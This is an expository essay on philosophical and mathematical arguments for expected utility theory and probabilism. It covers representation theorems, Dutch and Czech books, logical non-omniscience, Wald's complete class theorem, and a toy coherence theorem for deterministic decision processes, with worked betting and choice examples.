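Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, also rejects the usual ways of linking beliefs to preferences, but he thinks a different link can save the argument. On his view, beliefs and preferences ought to match, even though they need not match as a matter of fact or definition. For example, someone who is more confident of rain than of snow ought to prefer winning a prize if it rains to winning the same prize if it snows. Meacham and Weisberg call this principle Informed Preference.

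The principle handles Holmes's case well. His beliefs have changed, and he is now irrational because his preferences no longer fit them. We don't have to say that his condition is impossible or that he still believes what he believed before.

Christensen's principle, Informed Preference, does not deal with Zynda's example, because it concerns only which of two events the agent finds more likely, and 9p + 1 puts events in the same order as p. Meacham and Weisberg give a stranger function, 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns a probability of 0 into −1, 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 8 and 1 into infinity. Credences like these violate every law of probability but still satisfy Informed Preference.

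Accepting that only the order is real would remove this difficulty, but an order leaves out important facts about confidence. Meacham and Weisberg point out that hardly anyone would hesitate between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and staking it on George W. Bush being an alien, while most people would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The natural explanation is that the gap in confidence is huge in the first case and tiny in the second, but an order alone doesn't include the size of gaps. An order also can't show that one person is more confident of something than another person is.

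A modest version of the argument still works. If the preference axioms and Informed Preference both hold, then rational agents order events by likelihood in a way that satisfies some weak conditions that de Finetti proposed. For instance, if rain is more likely than snow, and no two of rain, snow and hail can happen together, then "rain or hail" is more likely than "snow or hail". But these conditions are more plausible than the preference axioms, so the argument is unlikely to convince anyone who doubts the conditions.

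### Utilities as a summary

Many economists and some philosophers would say that the problem rests on a misunderstanding. In their view, probabilities and utilities are only a convenient summary of preferences, so there is no further question about which numbers are the real ones. Elliott calls this view constructivism. For a constructivist, Zynda's numbers and Savage's both summarize the same facts, and Holmes's new beliefs, if he has any, are irrelevant to decision theory.

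This position is consistent, and it suits anyone who only wants to know whether a set of preferences meets the formal standard. But it means the theorems can't provide much of what people hoped to learn from them. If "maximise expected utility" just means "have preferences that satisfy the axioms", it can't also be a reason to satisfy them. Meacham and Weisberg make the same point about the weaker conclusion that agents should act as if they maximised expected utility. Anyone who draws that conclusion has already assumed that preferences should satisfy the axioms, and the theorem only restates this assumption in numbers. The traveller can't consult her utilities to decide between Bangkok and a lottery, because that decision is part of what defines them.

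The summary also needs more input than it may seem to. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott defends David Lewis's claim that choices fall far short of determining beliefs and desires, even for a perfectly rational agent. He argues that the theorems don't refute this claim, because they treat choices in a problematic way. The bus example gives some idea of the difficulty. An observer can see a woman board the bus, but to apply Savage's theorem, the observer must describe her act as one that gets her there early in light traffic and late in heavy traffic. That description fits her choice only if she believes the bus will do this, and the theorem was supposed to derive her beliefs from her choices.

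### When two representations say the same thing

Elliott's draft treats Zynda's numbers differently. He thinks credences are real psychological states that help cause preferences, but that two sets of numbers can differ without describing different minds. Length works the same way. Planks of 2 metres and 3 metres laid end to end make 5 metres. One could also record each length as 10 to the power of its metres and multiply instead of adding (10² × 10³ = 10⁵). Nobody would conclude that the planks had changed, or that length is unreal because addition works on only one of the scales.

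By Elliott's test, two theories describe the same psychology if one can translate each component of one theory, number by number, into the corresponding component of the other. The translation must leave preferences unchanged and must not depend on which credences are paired with which utilities. Zynda's credences pass this test, so they are the original probabilities on an unusual scale. Each probability p becomes 9p + 1, the utilities stay the same, and the new combination rule compensates for the change.

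Other representations of the same preferences fail the test. Suppose the mountaineer has a credence of 0.3 in a storm and 0.7 in fair weather. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 represent her preferences equally well if we halve the utility of everything that happens in a storm and multiply the utility of everything that happens in fair weather by 1.75. The products of credence and utility stay the same, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7. But an outcome that used to have a single utility now has one in storms and another in fair weather, so the old utilities can't be translated into the new ones number by number, and the new representation describes a different person who happens to have the same preferences.

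The test considerably weakens Zynda's objection. His example no longer shows that probabilistic and non-probabilistic credences are rivals, and it gives no reason to reduce credence to a mere order. But Elliott still faces underdetermination in the mountaineer's case, because her preferences fit both a credence of 0.3 in a storm and one of 0.6, which he counts as different states of mind. Holmes's case also stands, because Elliott insists that having certain credences involves more than having the preferences that go with them. On his account, the theorems describe a structure that an agent's psychology might have, and something besides preferences has to determine whether it does.

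### Starting from dominance

Easwaran reverses the procedure. He takes probabilities and differences in value as given, and asks which preferences they require. He starts with a form of dominance. If two acts depend on the same states, and one has a better outcome in every state, a rational agent prefers it. This principle is hard to dispute but settles very few choices. He then adds cases in which the agent should be indifferent, and combines them with dominance to extend the ranking. If A is better than B, and B is exactly as good as C, then A is better than C.

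Symmetry is one source of indifference. If a coin is fair, winning $1 on heads is as good as winning $1 on tails. A more powerful source is what Easwaran calls a trade-off. Two acts are equally good if one is better by some amount in certain states, the other is better by the same amount in other states, and the two sets of states are equally probable.

Together, these principles can settle choices that dominance alone cannot. An agent might have to choose between 1 unit of utility for certain and a fair coin toss that gives 3 units on heads and nothing on tails. Neither act is better in both states. But the toss is exactly as good as getting 1.5 units on heads and 1.5 on tails, because this only moves 1.5 units from one half of the probability to the other. Since 1.5 units are better than 1 in both states, the agent should prefer the toss, which also has the higher expected utility (1.5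 against 1). With numerical probabilities and values, Easwaran recovers all of standard expected utility theory in this way for acts on the same states, and he uses symmetry to extend it to acts on different states.

Easwaran also checks that adding indifferences never makes an act better than itself, and this forces him to use a stricter definition of dominance than the usual one. For example, one act might pay nothing, while another pays 2 units if an infinitely thin dart hits one exact point on a line, and nothing otherwise. The second is better in one state and worse in none. But a chain of trade-offs can make the two acts equally good, because adding or removing a single point doesn't change the probability of hitting a stretch of the line. Easwaran therefore says that one act dominates another only if it is better in every state.

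This approach has three advantages. Probabilities and utilities explain why certain preferences are rational, as people who use decision theory in practice tend to assume. No one needs to have opinions about all nine bus acts, because the theory is about what people ought to prefer if they considered those acts. Easwaran can also compare some games that have no finite expected utility. For example, he can say that the Leningrad game is better than the St Petersburg game because it pays one unit more whatever happens.

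Easwaran's theory starts from dominance, but it also depends on the trade-off principle. Someone who prefers the certain 1 unit to the coin toss has not made a dominated choice, since she does better than the toss if the coin lands tails. She has rejected the trade-off, perhaps because she cares more about avoiding the worst result than about doing equally well on average. Easwaran acknowledges that a modified version of his theory might suit people who are sensitive to risk in this way. The trade-off principle therefore plays the role that independence played for the traveller, and it needs its own defence.

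Easwaran also has to explain where the amounts being traded come from. For probabilities, he can appeal to arguments that credences should be probabilities because credences that aren't are further from the truth than they need to be. He has no comparable account of what makes one difference in value equal to another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered that question by appealing to indifference like the traveller's at 70%, and Easwaran allows that pursuing the question might lead back to a representation theorem.

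## What do sure-loss bets show about beliefs?

Unlike representation theorems, the Dutch book theorem is about losses: betting prices that violate the laws of probability allow a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Many philosophers think this helps to show that rational credences obey the laws of probability, a thesis called probabilism. There are three laws:

- *Non-negativity.* No proposition has a probability below 0.
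- *Normalisation.* A tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", has a probability of 1.
- *Additivity.* If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Writers on the subject call credences coherent if they obey these laws and incoherent if they don't.

### Making a book

Suppose Nora has a credence of 0.6 that a coin will land heads and 0.7 that it will land tails. If her credences set her prices, she will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on heads and 70 cents for one that returns a dollar on tails. A bookie who sells her both collects $1.30 and pays back $1, so she loses 30 cents however the coin lands. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.3 instead, the bookie would buy both bets from her for 70 cents, and she would have to pay out a dollar.

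The same method works for any failure of additivity. Suppose Nora has a credence of 0.3 that Amber will win a horse race, 0.2 that Biscuit will, and 0.6 that one or the other will. The last figure should be 0.5. The bookie sells her a $1 bet on "Amber or Biscuit" for 60 cents, and buys separate $1 bets on the two horses from her for 30 cents and 20 cents. She is 10 cents down before the race, and the race doesn't change that:

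| Winner | Bet on "Amber or Biscuit" | Bet on Amber | Bet on Biscuit | Total payout to Nora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | +$1 | −$1 | 0 | 0 |
| Biscuit | +$1 | 0 | −$1 | 0 |
| Another horse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a bettor will buy or sell $1 bets on two propositions that can't both be true at prices p and q, and a $1 bet that one or the other is true at price r. If r is greater than p + q, a bookie can sell her the third bet and buy the first two from her. The payouts cancel, so she loses r − (p + q) whatever happens. If r is less than p + q, the bookie reverses every bet and she loses (p + q) − r.

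Someone who breaks either of the other two laws can be made to lose money with a single bet. If she prices a $1 bet on a tautology below $1, she will sell it for less than the $1 she must pay out, and if she prices it above $1, she will buy it for more than the $1 it returns. If she gives any bet a negative price, she will pay somebody to take it from her, and she will lose even more if the bet wins.

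*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, a 2013 post on the blog M-Phi, presents a geometrical proof, due to de Finetti, that covers all the laws together. In the coin case, Nora's credences in heads and tails can be plotted as the point (0.6, 0.7). Heads is the point (1, 0), because "heads" is then true and "tails" false, and tails is the point (0, 1). The coherent credences are the points on the line between these two. Nora's point lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.45, 0.55). Her credences are each 0.15 higher than at that point, so equal stakes on heads and tails will guarantee her a loss.

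### Why coherent credences are safe

By itself, the Dutch book theorem gives no reason to have coherent credences, because it doesn't show that coherent credences protect anyone from a Dutch book. Hájek illustrates the gap by pointing out that people with incoherent credences will all die one day, but so will everyone else. If everyone were likewise open to a Dutch book, there would be no point in changing one's credences to avoid one.

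The argument therefore also needs the converse theorem, that no Dutch book exists at prices which obey the laws. John Kemeny, in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities*, and Sherman Lehman, in *On confirmation and rational betting*, published independent proofs of this in 1955. Suppose Nora's credences are 0.6 in heads and 0.4 in tails. Every bet at a matching price has an expected value of zero by her credences, and so does any finite collection of these bets, because expected values add up. A collection that lost money on both heads and tails would have a negative expected value, so there can't be one.

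This protection covers only sure losses. Nora could coherently have a credence of 0.9 that a fair coin will land heads and 0.1 that it will land tails, and still lose a fortune betting on it. As Hájek observes, a certain loss of a penny is better than a 99.9% chance of losing a million dollars.

Coherent credences can also lead to choices dominated by states. If Nora has a credence of 0 that the coin will land on its edge, she should be willing to give away a bet that pays a dollar if it does. She can't gain from this and might lose. Kemeny also considers a stricter criterion, due to the philosopher Abner Shimony, that rules out such choices. To meet it, Nora must never be certain of anything that her evidence doesn't logically guarantee. Kemeny describes the extra axiom this requires as highly controversial, and Hájek points out that Nora can consistently admit that the loss is logically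 possible while being completely confident it won't happen.

### From prices to beliefs

Applying the theorem to beliefs requires premises about how people value bets, and a sensible person can fail to satisfy any of them. One is that an agent with credence p finds p times the stake an acceptable price for a bet, whether she is buying or selling. Another, known as the package principle, is that bets that are acceptable individually are also acceptable together. Both rest on a third premise, that the agent values money linearly, so that a second dollar is worth as much to her as the first.

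The price you should pay for a bet does not always match your credence. Nobody should pay much for a bet on something that no one will ever verify, however likely it is. Hájek adapts another example from the philosopher Colin Howson. You may think that if the CIA were spying on you, you would almost certainly never know, because it hides such things well. Suppose you are offered a bet that you know about the spying, which is called off if there is none. You should value this bet highly, because by the time you find out that it is on, you will know about the spying.

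Brian Hedden has pointed out a different problem, which Susan Vineberg discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch book arguments. The usual calculation of whether a bet is fair multiplies the possible gain by the agent's credence that she will win, and the possible loss by 1 minus that credence. This assumes that her credences in winning and losing add to 1, which is part of what the argument is supposed to prove.

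This matters a great deal for Nora's original credences. If she pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on heads, she gains 40 cents on heads and loses 60 cents on tails. The bet is fair if the loss has a weight of 0.4: (0.6 × 40) − (0.4 × 60) = 0. But her credence in tails is 0.7, and with that weight the bet is worth (0.6 × 40) − (0.7 × 60) = −18 cents to her, so she should turn it down. If she prices bets this way, she will pay at most about 46 cents for the bet on heads and 54 cents for the one on tails. These prices add up to a dollar, so buying both bets no longer guarantees her a loss.

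A defender could reply that Nora pays the price whether she wins or loses, so only the prize should be multiplied by a credence. That restores the prices of 60 and 70 cents. The two methods always agree for coherent credences, so we can't use ordinary cases of good betting to decide which method Nora ought to use.

The package principle fails when one bet affects the value of another. Vineberg describes a man who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might spend $2 on either of two bets for a chance to win a newspaper to read on the way, but he won't take both, because then he might have to walk. In an example of Hájek's, a man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. He would happily bet on either, but she hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour would make the bet on her mood worse.

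Hájek notes that if the argument left out bets that interfere with each other, the theorem would be false, since someone's only incoherent credences might concern propositions for which the bets do interfere. The principle is least secure for infinite sets of bets, where each bet can be an improvement even though taking all of them is a disaster.

The third assumption, about money, fails for anyone who needs a particular sum. Suppose Nora has 60 cents and can't get home without a dollar for the bus. She thinks a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, but she might pay all 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads, since the money is no use to her otherwise. She might pay the same for a bet that pays a dollar on tails. Her prices add up to $1.20 even though her credences are coherent, so it would be a mistake to infer her credences from her prices.

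Paying the bets in units of utility instead of dollars would solve the bus fare problem. But the usual way to define utilities is through a representation theorem, and Hájek says this may make the Dutch book argument redundant, because a theorem like Ramsey's already provides probabilistic credences.

### Czech books

Even if all these premises hold, a parallel theorem shows that an agent's prices allow a set of bets that guarantees her a profit if and only if those prices violate the laws of probability. Nora, for example, will sell the bet on heads for 60 cents and the bet on tails for 70 cents, the same prices at which she will buy them. If someone buys both from her, she collects $1.30, pays out $1, and is 30 cents richer however the coin lands. Hájek calls such a set of bets a Czech book.

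In *Arguments For – Or Against – Probabilism?*, Hájek shows that the usual argument from sure losses is invalid as formulated. If the possibility of a sure loss were enough to show that credences should be coherent, the possibility of a sure gain would equally show that they should be incoherent. The argument therefore needs a reason to treat sure losses and sure gains differently.

His repair changes which bets the agent accepts. So far Nora has traded only at her own prices. But someone who will pay 50 cents for a bet will also pay 40, so Nora should accept every bet that is fair or favourable by her credences. People with coherent credences can then make sure gains too. If Nora thinks heads and tails are equally likely and someone offers her both bets at 40 cents each, she pays 80 cents and gets back a dollar however the coin lands.

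The same change does not expose coherent agents to sure losses. Every fair or favourable bet has an expected value of at least zero, so no finite collection of them can lose in every state. An incoherent agent can still suffer a sure loss, because she still accepts the fair bets that made up the original Dutch book. So although both kinds of agent can make sure gains after the change, only incoherent agents face sure losses of this sort.

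This restores the argument's asymmetry, but an incoherent person may still never lose money. As Vineberg points out, such a person might meet only people who offer the profitable side of the bets. The repaired theorem shows that incoherent agents have a liability that coherent agents don't, but it doesn't explain why having that liability is irrational.

### Truths that nobody has proved

Normalisation requires a credence of 1 in every tautology, including obvious ones, such as that it will either rain or not, and even those too long for anyone to recognise. Stronger versions of the law require the same credence in every logical truth, or in every necessary truth, which would include all of mathematics.

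In 1990, for example, nobody had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose a mathematician had a credence of 0.9 in it then. She would have sold a bet for 90 cents that paid the buyer a dollar if the theorem was true. The theorem is necessarily true, so she was bound to lose 10 cents. Yet 0.9 may have been a good judgement of the evidence, and a bookie who knew no more mathematics than she did would not have known which side of the bet to take.

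Hájek therefore describes the standard as an ideal for agents who are logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical truth, not for human beings. Vineberg adds that if the mathematician had to announce a price, 0 or 1 might have served her better than 0.9. An extreme price could have been right, while a clever opponent could always profit from a price in between. This gives her a reason to announce an extreme price, but not to be certain.

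Weakening the law to cover only tautologies causes a problem for the converse theorem, because someone could then satisfy all three laws and still sell, at a certain loss, a bet that nothing is both red and green all over. Another option, which Vineberg attributes to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, is to count a loss as sure only if it occurs in every state the agent considers possible. In 1990 the mathematician considered it possible that Fermat was wrong, so her 0.9 does not expose her to a sure loss in this sense. This standard seems more reasonable for people, but it constrains their beliefs less.

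Even where only tautologies matter, it can be extremely hard to tell whether a set of credences is coherent. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) shows that a finite list of credences is safe from a Dutch book exactly when some probability function fits all of them. Such a function spreads probability over the possible combinations of answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. Twenty questions have about a million combinations, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

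Some methods are more efficient than going through every combination, but *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) explains why the problem is NP-complete. A suitable probability function can be checked compactly once someone supplies it. Finding one is at least as hard as deciding whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, and no known method does this quickly in every case.

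A reader's comment on *Dutch books and decision theory an introduction* shows how the difficulty arises in betting. Take n descriptions of the week's weather, each covering three days, such as "rain on Monday, dry on Tuesday and rain on Friday". Suppose Nora sells a bet on each for $1, and each bet pays n + 1 dollars if its description is true. She collects n dollars, so she loses money if any description is true. Her loss is certain exactly when every possible week fits at least one description. With seven days, one could check all 128 possibilities, but with hundreds of days, checking may be hopeless. It may be just as hopeless for the bookie, so an agent whose incoherence is hard to find could be in little practical danger.

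*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a reasoner who has worked out only some consequences of its beliefs is open to a Dutch book from someone who has worked out others. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard for such reasoners. They imagine a market in mathematical sentences, where the prices are the reasoner's credences and a slow process proves theorems one after another. The prices only have to be safe from trading strategies that a computer can generate in polynomial time, which roughly means without the amount of computation growing too fast. The credences become logically consistent in the limit, but on any given day the reasoner may assign 0.9 to a true sentence that nobody has proved.

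### Learning from evidence

Dutch book arguments also apply to how credences change. The usual rule, conditionalisation, is that after learning E, one's new credence in A should be one's old credence in "A and E" divided by one's old credence in E. Suppose Nora has a credence of 0.2 that a medical test will be positive, and 0.1 that it will be positive and she is ill. After a positive result, her credence that she is ill should be 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5.

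Suppose she plans to raise it to 0.6 instead. David Lewis devised a strategy for making a book against anyone who plans to break the rule, and Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a version with three bets. With his prices, it works like this:

1. Nora pays 2 cents for a bet that returns 10 cents if the test is positive.
2. She sells for 50 cents a bet that pays $1 if she is ill. If the test is negative, this bet is off and she refunds the 50 cents.
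3. If the test is positive, she pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if she is ill.

If the test is negative, she loses the 2 cents. If it is positive, she gains 8 cents on the first bet and loses 10 cents by buying back for 60 cents what she sold for 50. Either way she is 2 cents poorer, even though each bet was fair by her credences when she made it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that agents who conditionalise are safe from this strategy.

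The bookie can't plan the first two bets unless Nora is already committed to a rule for changing her credences. The argument therefore counts against planning to break the rule. It is much weaker against someone who had no plan and ends up at 0.6.

A further assumption is that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true, as with a positive and a negative result. Vineberg reports an argument by Dmitri Gallow that agents who conditionalise can face a Dutch book when the pieces overlap. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, A, B and C, which Nora thinks equally likely. She will learn either "it is under A or B" or "it is under B or C". If she conditionalises, her credence in B will rise from a third to a half either way. A bookie can therefore pay her $2 for a bet that pays $6 if the ball is under B, and later sell it back to her for $3.

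The trouble disappears if Nora treats receiving a particular message as her evidence, because she will receive exactly one. If her informant tosses a coin to decide what to say when the ball is under B, her credence in B stays at a third after either message.

Conditionalisation protects Nora from one kind of book, but it also conflicts with Shimony's stricter criterion. The rule makes her certain that her test was positive, although logic alone does not guarantee it. She would therefore be willing to give away a bet that pays out if the test was negative, which might cost her money.

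### Coherent credences, incoherent preferences

Suppose Nora accepts the argument and changes her credences in heads and tails to 0.5 each. Her preferences can still violate the axioms of expected utility theory. She might rank pizza toppings in a circle, or have a preferential gap between an apple and an orange. Neither changes what she will pay for a bet that pays a dollar on heads, so neither makes a Dutch book possible. Someone who wanted to exploit her circular ranking by trading pizza slices with her would need a money pump.

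The premise that links credences to prices already assumes an attitude to risk, so being about risk doesn't set Independence apart. Suppose Nora thinks heads and tails equally likely but dislikes gambling. She will pay at most 40 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on either, and won't sell either bet for less than 60. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her with these two bets. If she buys both, she gets back more than she paid, and if she sells both, she collects more than she pays out. At worst she passes up a gain, by refusing the bets when they are offered one at a time at 45 cents each, though buying both would have made her 10 cents. The Dutch book argument assumes that anyone with a credence of 0.5 has a price of 50 cents, so it doesn't apply to Nora and doesn't show that her caution is irrational.

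Bets in units of utility would not help here either, because a representation theorem provides those units only for agents whose preferences already satisfy the axioms. Representation theorems and Dutch book theorems are easy to confuse. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes von Neumann and Morgenstern as having supported expected utility theory with a criterion analogous to "no Dutch book", but their theorem involves no losses. The Dutch book theorem constrains only credences and takes as given how much the agent values what she stands to win or lose.

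## Does avoiding dominated choices imply expected utility?

Unlike the Dutch book theorem, a few results connect dominated choices to an agent's values. The simplest concerns Robert, a hospital administrator in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows.

### One price for a life

Suppose Robert has $1.11 million and four options. Three are Yudkowsky's, and the ambulance makes a fourth:

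| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training nurses in hygiene | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| Ambulance | $400,000 | 2 | $200,000 |
| Liver transplant | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

His best option is to fund everything except the transplant. This saves 105 lives for $510,000. His choices are consistent with any price per life between $200,000 and $1 million.

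If he funds the transplant instead of the ambulance, he saves 104 lives, and no single price per life is consistent with his choices. He pays $1 million to save one person but refuses to pay $200,000 each to save two others. Funding the ambulance instead would save one more person and leave $600,000 unspent.

In general, if Robert funds one option and rejects another that costs less per life saved, he can save more people by moving money from the first to the second. So if he can't save more people by moving money, everything he funds costs no more per life than anything he rejects, and some price per life lies between the two.

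This assumes that Robert can move money in whatever amounts he needs. Yudkowsky mentions a programme that would save a hundred thousand lives for $200 million. That is cheap at $2,000 a life, but Robert can't buy it with a budget of $100 million. The result therefore holds only for options that are small enough relative to the budget.

Affordable options can cause the same problem. Suppose Robert has $1 million and can buy a scanner that saves seven people for $600,000, or either or both of two clinics that save five people each for $500,000. He should buy both clinics and save ten people. He then pays $100,000 per life at the clinics but turns down the scanner, which costs less than $86,000 per life. No single price per life fits these choices, even though they save as many people as his budget allows. If he could buy any fraction of an option, the theorem would hold exactly.

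Yudkowsky extends the idea to agents who want several things. If an orange is worth two apples to Alice, and a plum half an apple, she can value all her fruit in a common unit, which is all he means by utility here. He argues that if no such exchange rates fit her trades, she could have ended up with more of some fruit and no less of any other. This argument too requires divisible goods, and it doesn't yet involve chance.

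### The complete class theorem

Suppose Alice can trade an apple for a coin toss that yields an orange on heads and three plums on tails. By her exchange rates, the orange is worth 2 apples and the three plums are worth 1.5, so refusing is dominated state by state, whatever probability she gives to heads. If tails yielded only one plum, dominance would not settle whether she should trade. Yudkowsky claims that she must then weigh the two results by their probabilities. He appeals to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he admits he can't reduce to a simple demonstration. When there are only finitely many states, however, one can almost see the proof in a drawing.

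Consider a stallholder with room for one kind of stock. The numbers are utilities:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 10 | 0 |
| Sunglasses | 0 | 10 |
| Books | 4 | 4 |

Neither umbrellas nor sunglasses dominate books, because each does worse than books in one kind of weather. Yet no probability of rain makes books the best choice. If the probability is p, umbrellas have an expected utility of 10p and sunglasses have 10(1 − p). The larger of these is always at least 5, and the expected utility of books is never more than 4.

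So someone can avoid every option that another single option dominates and still not maximise expected utility. In the theorem, the stallholder can also choose at random. If she tosses a fair coin to choose between umbrellas and sunglasses, she averages 5 in rain and 5 in sun, which dominates the books.

Now plot each option as a point, with its payoff in rain on the horizontal axis and its payoff in sun on the vertical axis. Mixtures of two options lie on the line between them, so all the mixtures together fill a triangle with corners at (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The proof then runs as follows:

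1. Pick an undominated point of the triangle. Every point that would dominate it lies above it, to its right, or both, and none of those points belongs to the triangle.
2. The triangle and the region of dominating points don't overlap, and neither has any dents. A straight line can always separate two such shapes, and this one passes through the chosen point.
3. The line can't slope upwards, or it would cut into the region of dominating points. Its equation therefore has the form pa + (1 − p)b = c, where a is the payoff in rain, b is the payoff in sun, and p is between 0 and 1.
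4. If we read p as the probability of rain, the left side of the equation is expected utility. The whole triangle lies on the line or below it, so no available mixture has a higher expected utility than the chosen point.

The undominated points here are those on the edge from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The separating line runs along this edge, which makes p equal to one half. At the umbrellas' corner the line can also tilt, so any higher p works too. With three states the proof uses a plane instead of a line, and with more states, a hyperplane.

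The converse holds only if every state has a probability above zero. Someone who is certain of rain loses no expected utility by stocking umbrellas instead of something worth 10 in rain and 5 in sun, although the umbrellas are dominated. The other direction has a similar problem when the options form a curve. If they fill a quarter circle of radius 1, the point (1, 0) is undominated but is best only for someone who gives sun a probability of zero. This problem doesn't arise with a finite list of options and their mixtures, because that set has straight edges. With finitely many states, finitely many basic options and every mixture available, an option is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that are all above zero.

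The theorem comes from statistics, where the options are rules for deciding what to do after seeing some data. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, compared these rules by their risk, the expected loss from wrong decisions, in each possible state of the world. A Bayes solution is a rule that minimises the average risk for some prior probabilities over those states. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, for any other rule there is a Bayes solution whose risk is at least as low in every state. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, dealt with the case of finitely many distributions and decisions.

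### What the payoffs assume

The theorem starts from a table of numbers, so it assumes the agent can already rank all the outcomes and measure the differences between them. If the stallholder had a preferential gap between selling umbrellas in the rain and selling books in the rain, nobody could fill in the first column. The theorem therefore can't show that an agent who avoids dominated choices has no preferential gaps.

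The payoffs for the coin toss involve a further assumption. In rain, the toss is supposed to be worth 5, but nobody who tosses the coin gets 5. The stallholder gets 10 or nothing. If we treat the coin as part of the state of the world, the dominance disappears:

| | Rain, heads | Rain, tails | Sun, heads | Sun, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas on heads, sunglasses on tails | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
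| Books | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A cautious stallholder might prefer a sure 4 to an even chance of 10 or nothing. Given the payoffs in this table, she can stock books without making a dominated choice, even though no probabilities make books the best option. To fault her, we have to assume that a gamble with known chances is worth its average payoff, which is expected utility theory applied to coins. The theorem extends that way of valuing gambles from coins to the weather, where she hasn't been given the chances, but it gives her no reason to value coin gambles that way in the first place.

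Measuring the payoffs in von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities would guarantee the averaging, but only for agents who already satisfy their axioms. (Yudkowsky's hospital contains the same assumption on a small scale, because the hundred lives that hygiene training saves are an expected number.)

The probabilities in the theorem also need not be the agent's own. Suppose the stallholder is 90% confident of rain but stocks sunglasses. Her choice is undominated, but it maximises expected utility only for someone who thinks rain is unlikely, not by her own credences.

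### Choices that fit and preferences that don't

Even under all these assumptions, an agent can avoid dominated choices and still have preferences that violate the four axioms. Suppose the stallholder values coin tosses by their average but has no idea how likely rain is, so she judges each option by its payoff in the worse weather. The coin toss scores 5, books score 4, and umbrellas and sunglasses each score 0. She tosses the coin, which is also a best choice for an expected utility maximiser who thinks rain and sun are equally likely.

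But her preferences differ from that maximiser's. At even odds, umbrellas, sunglasses and the coin toss all have an expected utility of 5, so the maximiser is indifferent between them and likes books least. The stallholder strictly prefers the toss to umbrellas, and also prefers books to umbrellas. In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) proves more generally that people who follow Wald's approach always choose as if they were maximising expected utility, even if their preferences over acts don't fit the theory. This includes people who use Wald's minmax rule and so, like the stallholder, judge options by their worst case.

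The implication depends on the agent choosing a complete plan from a full set of mixtures. Suppose an investor thinks a bet has somewhere between a 40% and 60% chance of paying a dollar, and judges every trade by the least favourable figure in that range. She buys the bet below 40 cents, sells it above 60 cents, and does nothing in between. Refusing to trade at 45 cents fits a probability of 0.45, and refusing at 55 cents fits 0.55, but no single probability fits both. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, credit Dow and da Costa Werlang with showing in 1992 that people averse to unknown chances may stay out of a market over a wide range of prices, which no expected utility maximiser would do.

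That result assumes that investors know the price when they trade. Greinecker and Kuzmics show that the difference disappears if they must use limit orders, which are instructions to buy or sell once the price reaches a certain level. A simple example suggests why. Suppose the price is equally likely to be 45 or 55 cents, and the investor must decide beforehand what to do at each. If she plans to buy at 45 and sell at 55, she makes 5 cents on average whether or not the bet pays. Planning to do nothing makes her nothing, so she now has a reason to trade even by her own cautious standard. Her beliefs and attitude to uncertainty are the same in both markets, but she looks like an expected utility maximiser only when she must use limit orders.

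### A theorem without chance

Wentworth and Lorell prove a different kind of result in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). Their setting is a deterministic Markov decision process. At each step, the agent's policy picks an action, and the current state and action determine the next state. The policy can depend only on the time and the current state. Only the value of the final state matters.

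Suppose daily trains connect every pair of three towns, and a traveller's policy is to stay in whichever town she is in. If she starts in the first town, she is still there on the last day, when she could go to either of the others. So if her policy is optimal, neither of the others is better than the first. The same is true if she starts in the second or third town. Her policy can therefore be optimal only if all three towns are equally good, in which case every policy is optimal.

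The theorem generalises this example. Some policies are optimal only if every final state has the same value. These are exactly the policies whose choices between final states are inconsistent in a way that links all the states together.

The proof works backwards from the end, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state the agent can still reach. Suppose the agent can go to either A or B from two different states, and the policy goes to A from one and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, A and B must have the same value, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. If these equalities connect all the final states, they all have the same value. Otherwise, one can sort the final states into groups and number the groups in an order that agrees with the policy's choices. The policy is then optimal if those numbers are the values of the final states.

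Wentworth and Lorell stress that their proof doesn't require trades or anyone trying to exploit the agent. It also extends to nearly optimal policies, for which an inconsistent choice shows that two values are close instead of equal. But the theorem doesn't lead to expected utility, because it involves no probabilities. They say that adding a little randomness to the transitions would be easy, but that uncertainty about the current state would invalidate the proof.

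Allowing rewards along the way would also make the theorem trivial, since any policy could be made optimal by rewarding each of its steps. Wentworth and Lorell find it instructive that the theorem has to exclude such rewards, because they think coherence is a demanding standard only when an agent acts now for the sake of something much later.

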